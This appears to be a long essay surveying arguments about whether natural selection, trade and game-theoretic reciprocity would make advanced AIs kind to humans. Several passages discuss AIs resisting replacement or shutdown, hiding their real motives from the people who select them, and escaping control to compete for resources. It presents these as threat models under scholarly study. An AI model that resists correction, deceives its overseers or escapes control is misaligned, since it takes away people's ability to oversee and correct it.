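The model is an imperfect guide to relations between AIs and humans. It leaves out reputations and repeated dealings, which might allow generosity without war, and its groups all consist of the same kind of creature. Still, its simulations had fewer wars when fighters were common in every group, because the groups were then evenly matched. War was most likely and most deadly when one side was far stronger, which is worrying because much more capable AIs would be far stronger than humans.

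Researchers also disagree about whether war made humans cooperative. Rusch, Böhm and Herrmann's editorial *Parochial Altruism* (2016) distinguishes "in-group love" from "out-group hate" and traces the idea that they evolved together back to Darwin. *Parochial cooperation in wild chimpanzees* lists rival explanations, including the need to raise children together and to find food. If one of these is right, our ancestors could have become generous to one another without having enemies.

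### Trade with a weaker partner

If mutual advantage can keep groups at peace, humans might stay safe by trading with AIs, as Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety*. Their argument starts from current law, under which companies own their AIs and can switch off or reprogram any whose goals differ from the company's. A company would much rather have an AI whose goals overlap with its own by 80% than one whose goals overlap by 40%. The second AI therefore has reason to resist being replaced, and its resistance gives people more reason to shut it down. They model this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best strategy is to disable the other, even if the conflict would do both enormous harm.

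Salib and Goldstein argue that threatening AIs with punishment would not help much, because an AI that already expects to be shut down has little left to lose. Promising not to shut AIs down would not work well either, because an AI could not rely on people to keep the promise as AIs became more capable, and the promise would benefit one side only by making the other worse off. They instead propose letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue. Humans might then give an AI computing power in return for a cure for a deadly cancer. No court could enforce a contract not to destroy the other side, since nobody would be left to sue. But courts can enforce ordinary sales, and a long series of these may leave both sides better off than a war would.

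This requires humans to have something worth buying. They could sell whatever they still do better than AIs, and Salib and Goldstein argue that trade may be possible even after AIs become better at everything, because of comparative advantage. A party has a comparative advantage in a task if it gives up less of other things to do that task than its partner does. Here is an example with invented figures:

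| | Designs per hour | Repairs per hour | What one repair costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 100 | 10 | 10 designs |
| Human | 1 | 1 | 1 design |

Suppose that in an hour a human can produce one design or do one repair, while an AI can produce 100 designs or do ten repairs. If the AI needs one repair and does it itself, it spends six minutes on the repair and has time for only 90 designs. If it instead gives the human 5 designs in exchange for the repair, it can spend the whole hour designing and keep 95. The human gets 5 designs rather than the 1 they could have made alone. Both gain from the trade, even though the AI is better at both tasks.

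But the human also needs food, land and energy. Suppose that the resources that support the human for an hour of work could instead run an AI for 12 minutes, long enough to produce 20 designs. The human's repair is worth at most 10 designs to the AI, which can do the repair itself in the time it takes to make 10. The resources would therefore produce at least twice as much value if they were used to run the AI. If they go to the highest bidder, the human has to pay 20 designs for an hour's upkeep but can earn at most 10. In this example, people can earn a living only if an hour of their upkeep would run an AI for less than six minutes.

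Comparative advantage shows that a weaker party can gain from trade, but not that the stronger party gains more from trade than from taking the weaker party's resources. In the example, trade saves the AI 5 designs an hour, while taking the resources would give it 20. Salib and Goldstein stress that the gains from peaceful trade accumulate over time, but the gains from seizure would accumulate too. After 1,000 hours, the AI would have 15,000 more designs than if it had traded, so it would keep the peace only if it would lose more designs than that by fighting, or if something other than profit kept it from fighting.

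A reader of *AI rights for human safety*, a forum post about the article, asked whether highly capable AIs with property rights would soon own everything. The reply was that much depends on whether humans keep an absolute or comparative advantage in producing some goods. But humans will almost always have a comparative advantage in something, because that requires only that the ratios in the last column of the table differ, so the important question is whether that work would pay enough to live on. People who own land or shares could live on the income from them even if their work became worthless, but only as long as AIs respected their ownership.

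Hendrycks, by contrast, recommends against giving AIs rights for the next several decades, because rights would limit people's ability to decide which AIs spread. Salib and Goldstein fear that keeping AIs as property will provoke the conflict. A society could perhaps let AIs make contracts while controlling how they are copied, though the AIs would still have some of the same reasons to resist.

### AIs as domesticated animals

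In *The Selfish Machine*, Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich argue that Hendrycks goes wrong at an earlier step. They accept that AI development meets the minimal requirements for natural selection, but they say selection tends to produce selfish creatures when it is blind, meaning that nobody chooses the survivors. People choose which AIs to develop and release, so AI development is more like dog breeding.

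Biologists usually call an animal domesticated if humans control its reproduction. Breeders have selected many dogs for meekness and obedience, and people often kill dogs that attack humans or prevent them from breeding. Competition to reproduce can be as ruthless as in the wild, yet it favours friendly dogs. People have also bred fighting dogs, so the result depends on what the breeders want. Boudry and Friederich therefore insist that "domesticated" does not mean "safe". For example, armies might breed AIs to be lethal.

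*The Selfish Machine* argues that competition between companies can also reward safety. Flying has become much safer in a competitive industry, because passengers care about safety and airlines with bad records lose business. Nuclear power also became safer, with the help of strict regulation. In his February 2025 summary of the paper, Boudry adds that companies rush to correct chatbots that behave dangerously, and that even hostile governments have no use for AIs that turn against their makers.

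Hendrycks had anticipated part of this reply. He argues that competition mostly determines what people choose, because a company that selects less competitive AIs will lose to one that doesn't. On this view, almost all commercial AI development already proceeds by natural selection. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether customers and regulators will notice and punish selfish behaviour. A plane crash is obvious, but people may never find out that an AI deceived them. AI also has many more uses than aircraft or reactors, so regulators would have to consider more ways it could go wrong. Boudry and Friederich concede that this makes safety harder to achieve, but they see no reason to think it would favour selfishness in particular.

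An AI could also work out what its selectors want and hide its real motives. Boudry and Friederich reply that an AI would do this only if it were already somewhat selfish, so the objection assumes the selfishness it needs to explain. This is a fair point against the claim that selection would create selfish AIs from unselfish ones. But the initial selfishness could come from something else, such as a flaw in training, and selection for good behaviour would then favour AIs that hide it well. Boudry and Friederich do not rule out this kind of disaster, but they say it would be Darwinian only if the selfishness built up gradually over many generations.

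Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks about AIs that escape human control, which would be like domestic animals that go feral and regain control of their own reproduction. AIs that copied themselves without supervision and competed for computing power and money could develop the drives that Hendrycks fears, and would resist anyone who tried to switch them off. The computer scientist Pedro Domingos has imagined an extreme version in which an army confines millions of robots behind a wall and lets them fight for control of the factory that builds them. Boudry took such scenarios more seriously after the debate, while Friederich now worries less about evolution but still worries about other ways AI could cause a catastrophe.

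AIs that no longer depended on humans might direct their own development rather than evolve blindly. Boudry and Friederich ask why a superintelligent AI would submit to a process as clumsy as natural selection. But an AI that plans its own successors can still have to compete with rivals that plan theirs. The AIs would escape this pressure only if they could agree to limit competition, and such an agreement need not include humans.

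Domestication gives humans some protection, but only while they control which AIs multiply. Boudry wrote in 2025 that humans still had this control. Domestication also supports a different conclusion from Millidge's, because the AIs' friendliness would come from what people reward, not from competition among AIs.

### Kindness beyond its usefulness

In a forum comment on Hendrycks's paper, one reader argued that he underrates group selection. Groups of altruists can outdo groups of egoists if altruists can recognise one another and keep egoists out. AIs might be good at this because they could inspect each other's code, and an altruistic AI would have reason to build successors that share its goals. This strengthens the case that AIs would be altruistic toward one another, but gives little reason to expect altruism toward humans, who could not prove their intentions in the same way, unless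 it extended to them for some other reason.

The same reader pointed out that psychological altruism towards humans could help an AI survive if people tend to shut down AIs that show no concern for them. The argument holds only while people have that power, as with domestication.

Another commenter cited the philosopher Richard Joyce, who points out in *The Evolution of Morality* that a trait which evolved because it was useful can also produce behaviour that is not useful. Humans evolved to care for other humans, yet many also care about animals that can never repay them. The commenter argued that factory farming is not a counterexample, because some people campaign to abolish it, and Hendrycks's analysis would not lead us to expect such people. AIs might likewise come to care about humans while humans are useful to them and continue to care afterwards, or develop a concern for one another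 that is broad enough to include humans.

How long such concern would survive depends on how much it slows the AIs' reproduction and how quickly AIs replace one another. Suppose that kind AIs spend resources on humans and so multiply 1% less in each generation than otherwise identical AIs that do not. If the two types begin in equal numbers, there will be half as many kind AIs as others after 69 generations, and about one for every hundred after 460. In humans, 460 generations take more than 10,000 years, but they would take less than nine years if AIs produced a new generation every week. A smaller disadvantage would slow the decline proportionally, so at 0.01% it would take about 46,000 generations to reach the same point.

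The calculation also assumes that some AIs lack the concern. If every AI had it and made sure its successors did too, there would be no variation for selection to act on. The concern could then last even if it never benefited the AIs, until a copying error or a careless developer produced an AI without it.

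## The view that selection does not favour goodness

Kind AIs die out in that calculation because their kindness puts them at a disadvantage in every generation. An agent that plans far enough ahead could delay being kind, gathering resources as fast as its rivals do and using them to help others later. In his 2013 essay *Why might the future be good?*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano used this idea to argue that selection would eventually favour patience, whatever the patient agents valued. Hendrycks, by contrast, expects selection to favour selfishness, and Millidge thinks competition can favour kindness.

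### Selection for patience

Suppose one agent wants to fill the universe with happy people and another wants to fill it with copies of itself. If the first spends everything on happiness straight away while the second expands, the second will end up with nearly everything. But the first agent can foresee this, so it will expand just as fast, or find allies to stop its rival, and start making people happy once it holds a secure share. Any agent that cares about the distant future has the same reasons to survive, acquire resources and defend itself.

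Christiano gives two reasons why evolution has not worked like this so far. First, animals follow short-sighted drives rather than planning backwards from distant goals, so selection favours those whose drives happen to make them multiply. Second, parents cannot reliably pass on their values, because each child develops values afresh. Charitable foundations have a similar problem, since new staff slowly pull them back towards the values of the people they can hire.

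Machines could remove both limits. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi points out that AIs need not age or die, could use error correction to preserve detailed information about their values, and could perhaps return to an earlier version of themselves if their goals drifted.

Small differences in patience could matter a lot over long periods. Suppose two lineages of agents start with equal resources and earn a continuous return of 3.0% a year. One reinvests everything, while the other spends 0.1% of its resources each year on its own enjoyment and so grows at 2.9%. After 5,000 years the first lineage has e^(0.001 × 5,000) = e^5 ≈ 148 times as much as the second. The result is the same whether the first lineage is saving to relieve suffering or to make paperclips.

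Neither lineage could grow at these rates for so long, because even the slower one would multiply its resources by a number with more than 60 digits. But the ratio between them depends only on the gap between the rates, so it would be the same if one lineage grew at 0.1% and the other did not grow at all.

Christiano was optimistic because of what he thought people want for the distant future, not because of competition. He guessed that a future shaped by humanity's long-term preferences would be perhaps ten times worse than one shaped by his own values, and probably not 1,000 times worse. By the same argument, if most of the patient agents wanted paperclips, the future would be full of paperclips.

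### Fanatics, hesitation and time

Crawford (2024), in *Should we expect the future to be good?*, breaks the essay into three premises and disputes all of them:

1. Those who care most about the future will have the most influence over it.
2. Their values are, on the whole, only modestly worse than Christiano's, as judged by Christiano.
3. If people with such values shape the future, it will be good.

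Crawford calls people who care strongly about the distant future longtermists, and those who roughly share Christiano's values aligned longtermists. To track how groups spread, Crawford uses the replicator equation from evolutionary game theory:

dx/dt = x(f − f̄)

Here x is a group's share of the population, f is the rate at which the group spreads, and f̄ is the population's average rate. A group's share rises whenever it spreads faster than average. Suppose aligned longtermists start as 1% of the population and spread at a rate of 1.5, while everyone else is short-sighted and spreads at a rate of 1. After ten units of time the longtermists make up 60% of the population, and their share keeps rising towards 100%.

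But religious and political fanatics also make plans for the distant future. Crawford adds a fanatical group that starts at 0.2% and spreads at a rate of 1.8. The aligned longtermists now rise to just over 20% and then decline as the fanatics take over.

Crawford admits that no group is likely to stay ahead permanently. In another run, ten fanatical groups take turns spreading quickly and spread slowly the rest of the time. The aligned longtermists come to outnumber them, even though some fanatical group is always spreading faster. The outcome therefore depends on which group spreads fastest on average over the long run, and Crawford thinks nobody has a principled way to estimate this. Fanatical movements have often grown quickly in times of fear, as Nazism did in the 1930s, but people willing to compromise find allies more easily.

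The example of the fanatics is consistent with the claim that selection favours patience, since a fanatic who plans a thousand years ahead is just the kind of agent that Christiano expects to do well. But it undermines the inference that selection for patience leads to a good future.

Crawford also doubts that people who care about the future will have the most influence over it. Careful people hesitate because they know that a drastic step could turn out badly and that their own moral views may be mistaken. Someone with short-term aims can change the distant future without caring about it. Even if aligned longtermists had sole control, they might fail to give AIs their values, or succeed and later regret the values they had chosen.

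Selection for patience also takes time. In the example above, the patient lineage needs almost 700 years to become twice as rich as the other. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse raise this problem in *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay published by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. They accept that people who do not discount the future may gradually come to own more of it, but point out that the most important decisions could be made soon and be permanent. They add that patience need not be altruistic. Someone could want 2,000 years of bliss for themselves exactly twice as much as 1,000 years, and save up for it.

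### Copying a rival's strategy

Christiano later applied a similar idea to conflict between people and AIs. In his 2019 post *The strategy-stealing assumption*, he imagines that unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and humans control 99%. Suppose the humans split into 99 groups, each able to gain influence as well as the AI can. The AI would then have no advantage over any single group, so all 100 parties should finish with equal shares, and humans would keep 99% of the total. He credits this reasoning to the researcher Jessica Taylor.

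The strategy-stealing assumption is that agents with good values can copy any competitive strategy that agents with other values use. The name comes from a game theory argument that the second player in noughts and crosses cannot have a strategy that always wins, because the first player could make any opening move and then use the same strategy.

In his July 2025 talk *Can goodness compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that this assumption may well be false. He is sure that humans would be worse workers than advanced AIs, but that is not his argument. People could employ capable AIs to pursue human values, just as parents who are not good at fighting can hire a security guard to protect their children. Carlsmith supposes that this works and that the AIs do what people want, then asks whether good values would still put their holders at a disadvantage.

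He distinguishes this problem from negative-sum races, in which competition leaves everyone worse off than they could have been. For example, two countries may build huge arsenals only because each fears the other's, or several civilisations may waste most of the resources they find by racing to settle the universe first.

The spread of farming may be a historical example. As Assadi explains, farming fed more people from the same land, so farmers tended to defeat hunter-gatherers in fights over territory. Early farmers were less well fed and had more diseases, and most people would probably have rejected the change if given a choice.

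Coordination could prevent such races. All the participants would prefer a slower race or smaller arsenals, so they need only an agreement that each can trust the others to keep. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic that better technology will help with such coordination.

He is less optimistic about agents with what he calls locust-like values, which prize growth and the consumption of resources for their own sake. Suppose an agent could burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% sooner. Neither a utilitarian nor an agent that wanted to turn the galaxy into paperclips would want to do this, so they could agree not to, but a locust would rather burn it. The good agent cannot copy this strategy without destroying what it wanted the galaxy for, and it has no agreement to offer that the locust would prefer. Reciprocity works in the repeated donation game because a defector loses something it wants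 when others stop cooperating, but a player that valued defection for its own sake would have little to lose.

Carlsmith lists other ways good values could be a handicap. An agent that refuses to lie or steal has fewer options than one that will do either, and some values may be easier to spread by persuasion. The most competitive strategy might involve suffering or tyranny, which good agents would want to avoid and other agents might never think about.

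Good agents may also need to protect the frail, such as biological humans. This is a problem for the patience argument, because people alive today cannot wait 5,000 years for help. If protecting them used 0.1% of an agent's resources every year, the agent would grow at 2.9% a year instead of 3.0%, and after 5,000 years it would have about 1/148 as much as a rival that let them die.

But the resources needed for protection might not grow as fast as the agent does. Suppose protection takes a fixed amount each year, equal to 0.1% of the agent's initial resources. As the agent grows, this becomes a tiny share of its budget, and in the long run the agent has only about 3% less than its rival. Protecting the frail is therefore a severe handicap only if it takes more and more resources, perhaps because the protected population grows or the rivals' weapons improve.

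Value drift, a gradual change in what a lineage of agents values, is harder to deal with. An agent that wants its successors to share its values has to check each new design, and may have to reject a powerful one that it cannot check, while an agent that does not care what its successors value can adopt whatever works best. Because the checking has to be repeated every generation, it could slow growth permanently. This challenges a basic assumption of Christiano's argument, that agents can pass on their values without losing much.

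An audience member pointed out that some of these handicaps affect bad agents too. A paperclip-maker would also want its successors to care about paperclips. Carlsmith conceded that it was a little unfair to pick whichever rival would do best against good values, and that such a rival might never arise. But he thinks selection could gradually push agents toward becoming such a rival, because an agent that begins to want growth for its own sake may gain an advantage over one that wants it only as a means.

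If agreements cannot stop locusts, the remaining option is to prevent anyone from creating them or to stop them from growing. Carlsmith thinks the best futures would probably require a good deal of this, and he finds that frightening. An authority that could limit reproduction, space travel and technology everywhere could also become a tyranny or end all progress.

### Whether space favours defenders

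One commenter on the talk thought that Carlsmith was too worried about locusts. The commenter put the chance that defence will be easier than attack in space at perhaps 80%, in which case good agents could keep their galaxies without outgrowing anyone. On that estimate, ignoring locusts would reduce the future's expected value by only about 20%. The 80% is a guess, and Carlsmith had said in the talk that he was surprised at how confident people are about space warfare.

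Defence can stop a small difference in growth from building up. Suppose the two lineages in the earlier example fill all available space after 500 years, and each can then defend what it has. The faster lineage will have only 1.65 times as much as the slower one, which keeps about 38% of the total forever. Assadi compares this to hunter-gatherers on remote islands, such as the Andamanese, who kept their way of life because farmers could not reach them.

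However, if whoever reaches a galaxy first can hold it, arriving early is more valuable. Another comment on the talk warned of a race to launch space probes, which would disadvantage anyone who wanted to think carefully first. It also raised the possibility of vacuum decay, a hypothetical physical process that would destroy everything it reached. If a small group could trigger it, strong defences would not help, and everyone would need to watch everyone else.

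### How bleak a competitive world would be

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered where unchecked competition might lead. Humans spend a lot of time on music, jokes, games, art and conversation, perhaps partly because these habits helped our ancestors attract partners and allies. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, such habits stop being useful in this way, and agents that only work reproduce faster than agents that value enjoyment and gradually replace them, although civilisation might keep becoming more complex and intelligent. In another, software minds replace more and more of their own parts with efficient specialised programs until nobody conscious remains. Bostrom concluded that, under some conditions, only a globally coordinated policy that changed which traits succeed could prevent such outcomes.

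One reply, suggested by the patience argument, is that agents who value enjoyment could work as hard as everyone else now and enjoy themselves later. This would work only if the competition eventually eased, and Assadi gives a reason to doubt that it would. If there is a limit to how much wealth a given quantity of resources can yield, a growing population would eventually leave everyone at subsistence level, with nothing to spare for enjoyment.

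Carlsmith suspects that people exaggerate how empty a locust world would be, and he came to regret the word "locust" because it makes such agents sound like pests. The agents would probably be extremely intelligent, because they would have to build spaceships, solve new problems and outwit rivals. If any mind that can model itself and the world is conscious, they would be conscious, though he stresses that nobody knows. He is less hopeful that they would feel pleasure. He grants that competition might reward some cooperation and friendship, but adds that people are often not nice to the weak.

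A locust world might also be varied. Carlsmith notes that competitiveness is not a single quality, since a shark beats a gorilla in water but loses to it on land. Like Millidge with his plankton, he can imagine a changing ecosystem of different strategies instead of copies of one winner. He compares such a future to nature today, which some people admire and others find appalling. He still thinks totally unconstrained competition could plausibly be very bad, and that nobody should simply accept it.

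### Futures in which nobody aims at the good

MacAskill and Moorhouse ask whether the future could turn out nearly as good as possible without anyone trying to make it so. They assume that only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the possible value, and compare reaching one to sailing to a small, distant island. A crew who did not care about the island would land on it only by an extraordinary coincidence.

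However, some processes do produce rare outcomes without aiming at them. Very few possible genomes produce a working wing, yet flight has evolved several times. This is the best precedent for the hope that competition will produce goodness, but flight evolved because it directly helped animals survive and reproduce. Goodness would need to help AI agents succeed in a similarly direct way.

Self-interest might lead people to make the world better without intending to. Few people in history tried to make the whole world richer, but it became much richer anyway, because both sides usually gain from trade. Other improvements might come about in the same way. But self-interested people have little reason to create happy lives that bring them no benefit, and they might create bad lives that do, such as those of digital servants. If the best possible experiences belonged to minds very unlike ours,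 few people would pursue them out of self-interest.

Some good things might be useful for almost any goal. Whatever future agents want, they will probably acquire knowledge, build complicated systems and satisfy some preferences, all of which may be valuable in themselves. But agents who valued knowledge or friendship only as a means to other goals would have less of it than agents who valued it for its own sake. The Forethought essay illustrates this with two people who own books. Bob buys them because it is useful to be well read, while Alice wants to own as many as possible, so she ends up with far more.

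MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that such a future might be very good by today's standards, but would probably fall far short of the best possible one. Their conclusion depends on the assumption that few possible futures come close to the best. Someone who thinks that a merely pleasant world would capture most of what matters has less reason to worry.

A shared morality would not be enough either, because competition could lead to a future that almost nobody wanted. Assadi calls this an evolutionary future and names three things that could prevent it: a world government, strong coordination between many powers, or a strong advantage for defenders. If an evolutionary future is inevitable when all three are absent, its probability is at least the probability that all three fail to appear. Someone who gives each a 50% chance of appearing, supposing that the others have failed to, should put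 the risk at 12.5% or more. To bring this minimum below 1%, they would have to give each about an 80% chance.

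## Whether reciprocity and reputation favour cooperation or only permit it

Assadi lists strong coordination between many powers as one thing that could prevent an evolutionary future. Where no authority enforces agreements, that coordination would have to rest on reciprocity or reputation. Nowak's thresholds, b/c > 1/w for repeated dealings and b/c > 1/q for reputations, give the conditions under which cooperation can last once it is common. They don't show whether selection would make cooperation common, or whether much worse arrangements could last just as well.

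### Axelrod's tournaments

Around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited game theorists to submit computer programs to play the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each program played every other for 200 rounds, and the one with the highest total score won. Tit-for-tat won this tournament and a second one. Axelrod attributed its success to four properties, which *Evolution of strategies in iterated games* lists as niceness (never defecting first), readiness to retaliate, forgiveness once the other player cooperates again, and clarity.

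But tit-for-tat never outscores the program it is playing, because it defects only after the other has. As García and Traulsen (2025) point out in *Picking strategies in games of cooperation*, a tournament with different rules would have had a very different result. Suppose two tit-for-tat players and two constant defectors play 200-round matches with b = 3 and c = 1. Each tit-for-tat player earns 400 against the other and loses 1 to each defector, for a total of 398. Each defector gains 3 against each tit-for-tat player and nothing against the other defector, for a total of 6. Tit-for-tat wins easily on total points, but the defectors would win if the prize went to whoever won the most matches.

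Tit-for-tat also performs badly when players make mistakes. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, the other retaliates, the first retaliates in turn, and they take turns exploiting each other. Their average payoff falls from 2 per round to 1 until another accident happens.

Later tournaments have not produced a general winner. Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024), in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, ran 195 strategies through thousands of tournaments and found none that did well across different kinds of tournament. Harper, Knight and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, used machine learning to train strategies against more than 170 opponents. The trained strategies won standard tournaments against those same opponents, but this is little evidence of how they would do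 against unfamiliar strategies.

### The folk theorem

An equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by switching alone. Two players who always defect are in equilibrium, and so are two tit-for-tat players if the chance w of another round is high enough. Game theorists knew by the 1950s that repeated games have a vast number of equilibria, and they called the result the folk theorem because it circulated before anyone published it. In the repeated donation game, for any pattern of moves that gives both players an average payoff above 0, which is what mutual defection gives them, some equilibrium produces that pattern if w is high enough.

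The proof uses a trigger strategy, in which both players follow the chosen pattern until one departs from it, and then both defect for ever. A player who departs saves at most c, the cost of one act of help, but loses the gains from later rounds. If those rounds are worth v each on average, the loss is roughly wv/(1 − w), which grows without limit as w approaches 1. So for any positive v, the loss exceeds c when w is close enough to 1. The threat is believable because, once both players are defecting, neither gains by being the one to stop.

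The pattern of cooperation need not be fair. Suppose Ann helps Bob in every round, while Bob helps Ann only in every second round. With b = 3 and c = 1, Ann averages 0.5 a round and Bob 2.5. In a round when Bob helps, Ann can save 1 by refusing, but she then gives up the later rounds of the arrangement. If w is 0.5, those rounds are worth nothing to her on balance, because the next one costs her 1 and the gains after that may never come, so the arrangement collapses. If w is 0.9, they are worth about 3.8 to her, so she keeps helping.

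Full mutual help and constant defection are both stable at either value of w. Raising w from 0.5 to 0.9 therefore adds an unfair bargain to the stable outcomes without removing any of the bad ones. Which outcome emerges depends on the starting point. *Computational Foundations for Strategic Coopetition* (2026) lists the players' history, their trust in one another and their means of communication among the deciding factors.

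### Why cooperation collapses and returns

None of these outcomes is permanent in an evolving population. Robert Boyd and Jeffrey Lorberbaum proved in 1987 that no pure strategy, meaning one that never chooses its moves at random, is evolutionarily stable in the repeated prisoner's dilemma when further rounds are likely enough. Under Nowak's condition, tit-for-tat can resist constant defectors, but not every mixture of mutant strategies.

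Tit-for-two-tats retaliates only after two defections in a row. Among tit-for-tat players it always cooperates, so it does exactly as well as they do. But suppose mutation introduces a few suspicious players, who defect in the first round and then copy their partner's last move. When w is 0.75, tit-for-tat falls into alternating retaliation with them and earns about 2.9 per encounter. Tit-for-two-tats does not retaliate against the single defection, so it settles into cooperation and earns 5, and it spreads while tit-for-tat declines. For every pure strategy, there is another that does equally well among its players and better against some third strategy.

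In that example the newcomer is more forgiving than the strategy it replaces, which lets defectors invade later. *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (García and van Veelen, 2018) describes how this happens. In a population of tit-for-tat players, unconditional cooperators do as well as everyone else, so chance alone can make them common. Constant defectors can then exploit them. With b = 3, c = 1 and w = 0.75, an encounter lasts four rounds on average, and tit-for-tat players and unconditional cooperators earn 8 from each encounter among themselves. A defector earns 3 from a tit-for-tat player and 12 from an unconditional cooperator, so defectors spread once unconditional cooperators exceed five ninths of the population.

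Cooperation can return through a similar accident. Among constant defectors, the suspicious players do no worse than the rest, so their share of the population can grow by chance. Once it reaches about 26%, a strategy that cooperates twice before it starts copying its partner earns more than the defectors do, and cooperation returns.

García and van Veelen simulated populations of 512 and 1,024 with these payoffs (each increased by 1) and let strategies grow to any complexity. The populations moved back and forth between cooperation and defection. In an earlier analysis, the same researchers had attributed more than 80% of such moves to this two-step invasion in populations above 500. They conclude that cooperation collapses "regardless of how smart strategies are", and that the way new strategies arise matters more than the agents' intelligence. If they are right, greater intelligence alone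 would not let AI agents settle permanently on cooperation.

### Extortion and generosity

In 2012 the computer scientist William Press and the physicist Freeman Dyson discovered that one player in a repeated prisoner's dilemma can fix the relation between the two players' long-run scores, whatever the other player does. They called the strategies that do this zero-determinant strategies. A player needs to remember only the last round to use one.

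Here is an extortionate example for b = 3 and c = 1, built from the formulas in Stewart and Plotkin (2013), *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*. The extortioner cooperates with these probabilities:

- 0.8 after both players cooperated
- 0.5 after it defected and the other cooperated
- 0.3 after it cooperated and the other defected
- 0 after both defected

Over many rounds, the extortioner's opponent averages exactly half of the extortioner's score. If the opponent always defects, both get 0. If the opponent always cooperates, it gets about 1.14 per round and the extortioner gets 2.29, more than the 2 that each would get from mutual cooperation. An opponent that tries to raise its own score therefore learns to cooperate fully, which also raises the extortioner's score.

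*Extortion outperforms generosity in iterated Prisoners' Dilemma* (2015) reports an experiment in which people playing against computer programs gave in to extortion. They cooperated with an extortionate program as often as with a generous one, and their cooperation increased over time. The extortionate program scored significantly higher than the generous one, and in half of its matches it scored more than it would have through mutual cooperation.

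Stewart and Plotkin's reply concerns populations, where a strategy also has to play against copies of itself. A generous zero-determinant strategy gives both players the full payoff of mutual cooperation or else takes the larger loss itself. One example always returns cooperation and forgives a defection with probability 2/11. If the extortioner above meets this player, their average payoffs per round are:

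| | Against a generous player | Against an extortioner |
|---|---|---|
| Generous player | 2 | 0.5 |
| Extortioner | 1 | 0 |

An extortioner earns twice as much as a generous player when the two meet. Yet in a large population the generous type earns more on average, whatever the mix. Against a generous player, another generous player earns 2 and an extortioner earns 1. Against an extortioner, a generous player earns 0.5 and another extortioner earns 0. In a population of two, with one of each, the extortioner earns more because the generous player has no other generous player to cooperate with.

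Using the same b and c, Stewart and Plotkin simulated populations of 100 that started as extortioners and evolved towards generosity. When they allowed any strategy with a memory of one round, the populations spent more than 100 times as long near the most robust generous strategies as expected by chance. This is evidence that selection can favour forgiving cooperation.

The result assumes a single population whose members all play and copy one another. *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2012) models two separate populations that play each other and evolve at different speeds. In this model, extortion can win in the slower population and let it exploit the faster one, because the faster population adapts to accommodate the slower one.

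Humans and AIs would be separate populations in this sense, and it is not obvious which would adapt more slowly. Developers can replace a model within months, while human nature barely changes, which suggests that people might hold out for better terms. But within a single series of dealings, an AI with fixed weights and a fixed policy is the side that does not adapt, like the extortionate program in the experiment.

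### Who counts as good

Indirect reciprocity needs a rule for judging others as well as a rule for deciding whom to help. The simplest judging rule is image scoring, in which anyone who helps gains a good reputation and anyone who refuses gets a bad one. If Ann refuses to help a known cheat, she avoids losing 1 unit of payoff, but onlookers now count her as a cheat too, and she loses 3 units each time someone later refuses to help her. She would do better to help the cheat, and then cheating becomes advantageous. *Incomplete Reputation Information and Punishment in Indirect Reciprocity* (2025) therefore treats such rules as too simple to maintain cooperation.

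The remedy is to judge an act by its context. Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa examined every rule that considers whether the donor helped, the donor's own reputation and the recipient's reputation, which makes eight cases to judge as good or bad. The eight most successful norms, known as the leading eight, agree on five of these cases. Helping a good person earns a good reputation and refusing to help one earns a bad reputation, whatever the donor's own reputation, and a good person who refuses to help a bad one stays good. The norms cover every combination of judgements on the other three cases, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 of them. For example, helping a bad person makes the helper bad under the norm called stern judging but not under simple standing.

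Ohtsuki and Iwasa assumed that everyone has the same opinion of each person, as if a central authority published the ratings. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* explains that when people judge privately, they can disagree, and disagreements spread. Suppose Ann misreads one of Cara's actions, wrongly decides that Cara is bad, and refuses to help her. Everyone else thinks Cara is good, so they decide that Ann is bad, and Ben refuses to help Ann. Ann thinks well of herself, so she decides that Ben is bad, and she now disagrees with the others about all three people.

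Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information*, found that most of the leading-eight strategies stop being stable when people misperceive one another's actions. Even when one of these strategies evolves, cooperation can drop considerably if errors are common. *Evolutionary stability of cooperation by the leading eight norms in indirect reciprocity* (2023) reports that earlier theory had shown that the simple standing norm, unlike stern judging, can survive private and noisy judgement.

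Norms can also change. García and Traulsen describe a model in which agents choose among four ways of acting on reputations. Cooperation is common when stern judging applies to everyone, but it collapses when agents can also choose among 16 norms. Agents who act alike but judge differently earn the same payoff, so norms drift through the population much as unconditional cooperation drifts among tit-for-tat players. In *The rise and fall of cooperation through reputation and group polarization*, a new way of judging spreads through a cooperative population and splits it into opposing groups, after which defectors can invade.

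Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase (2025), in *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise*, derive the conditions under which norms, including those that use costly punishment, are stable despite errors. These conditions determine which norms can last, but not which of them a population will adopt.

### Punishment and "anything else"

Withdrawing help to discipline a large group also hurts members who did nothing wrong. Direct punishment avoids this, but it burdens whoever does the punishing. Henrich and Boyd (2001) explain that people who punish defectors benefit everybody, so those who cooperate but leave the punishing to others do better than the punishers.

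Boyd and Richerson (1992), in *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups*, analyse a strategy whose players cooperate, punish anyone who does not, and also punish anyone who fails to punish. If the penalties are large enough, the strategy is stable once most players use it. But the same kind of punishment can stabilise any costly behaviour, whether or not it benefits the group.

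Suppose the members of a group walk round a certain tree every morning. The walk helps nobody and lowers each walker's payoff by 1. Anyone who skips it loses 2 as a penalty, and so does anyone who fails to punish a skipper. Carrying out a punishment lowers the punisher's payoff by 0.5. Each member therefore does better by walking and by punishing anyone who skips, as long as the others do the same, even though a group of 100 loses 100 units every day. Since everyone walks, members almost never have to punish anyone, and they lose almost nothing by being ready to do so.

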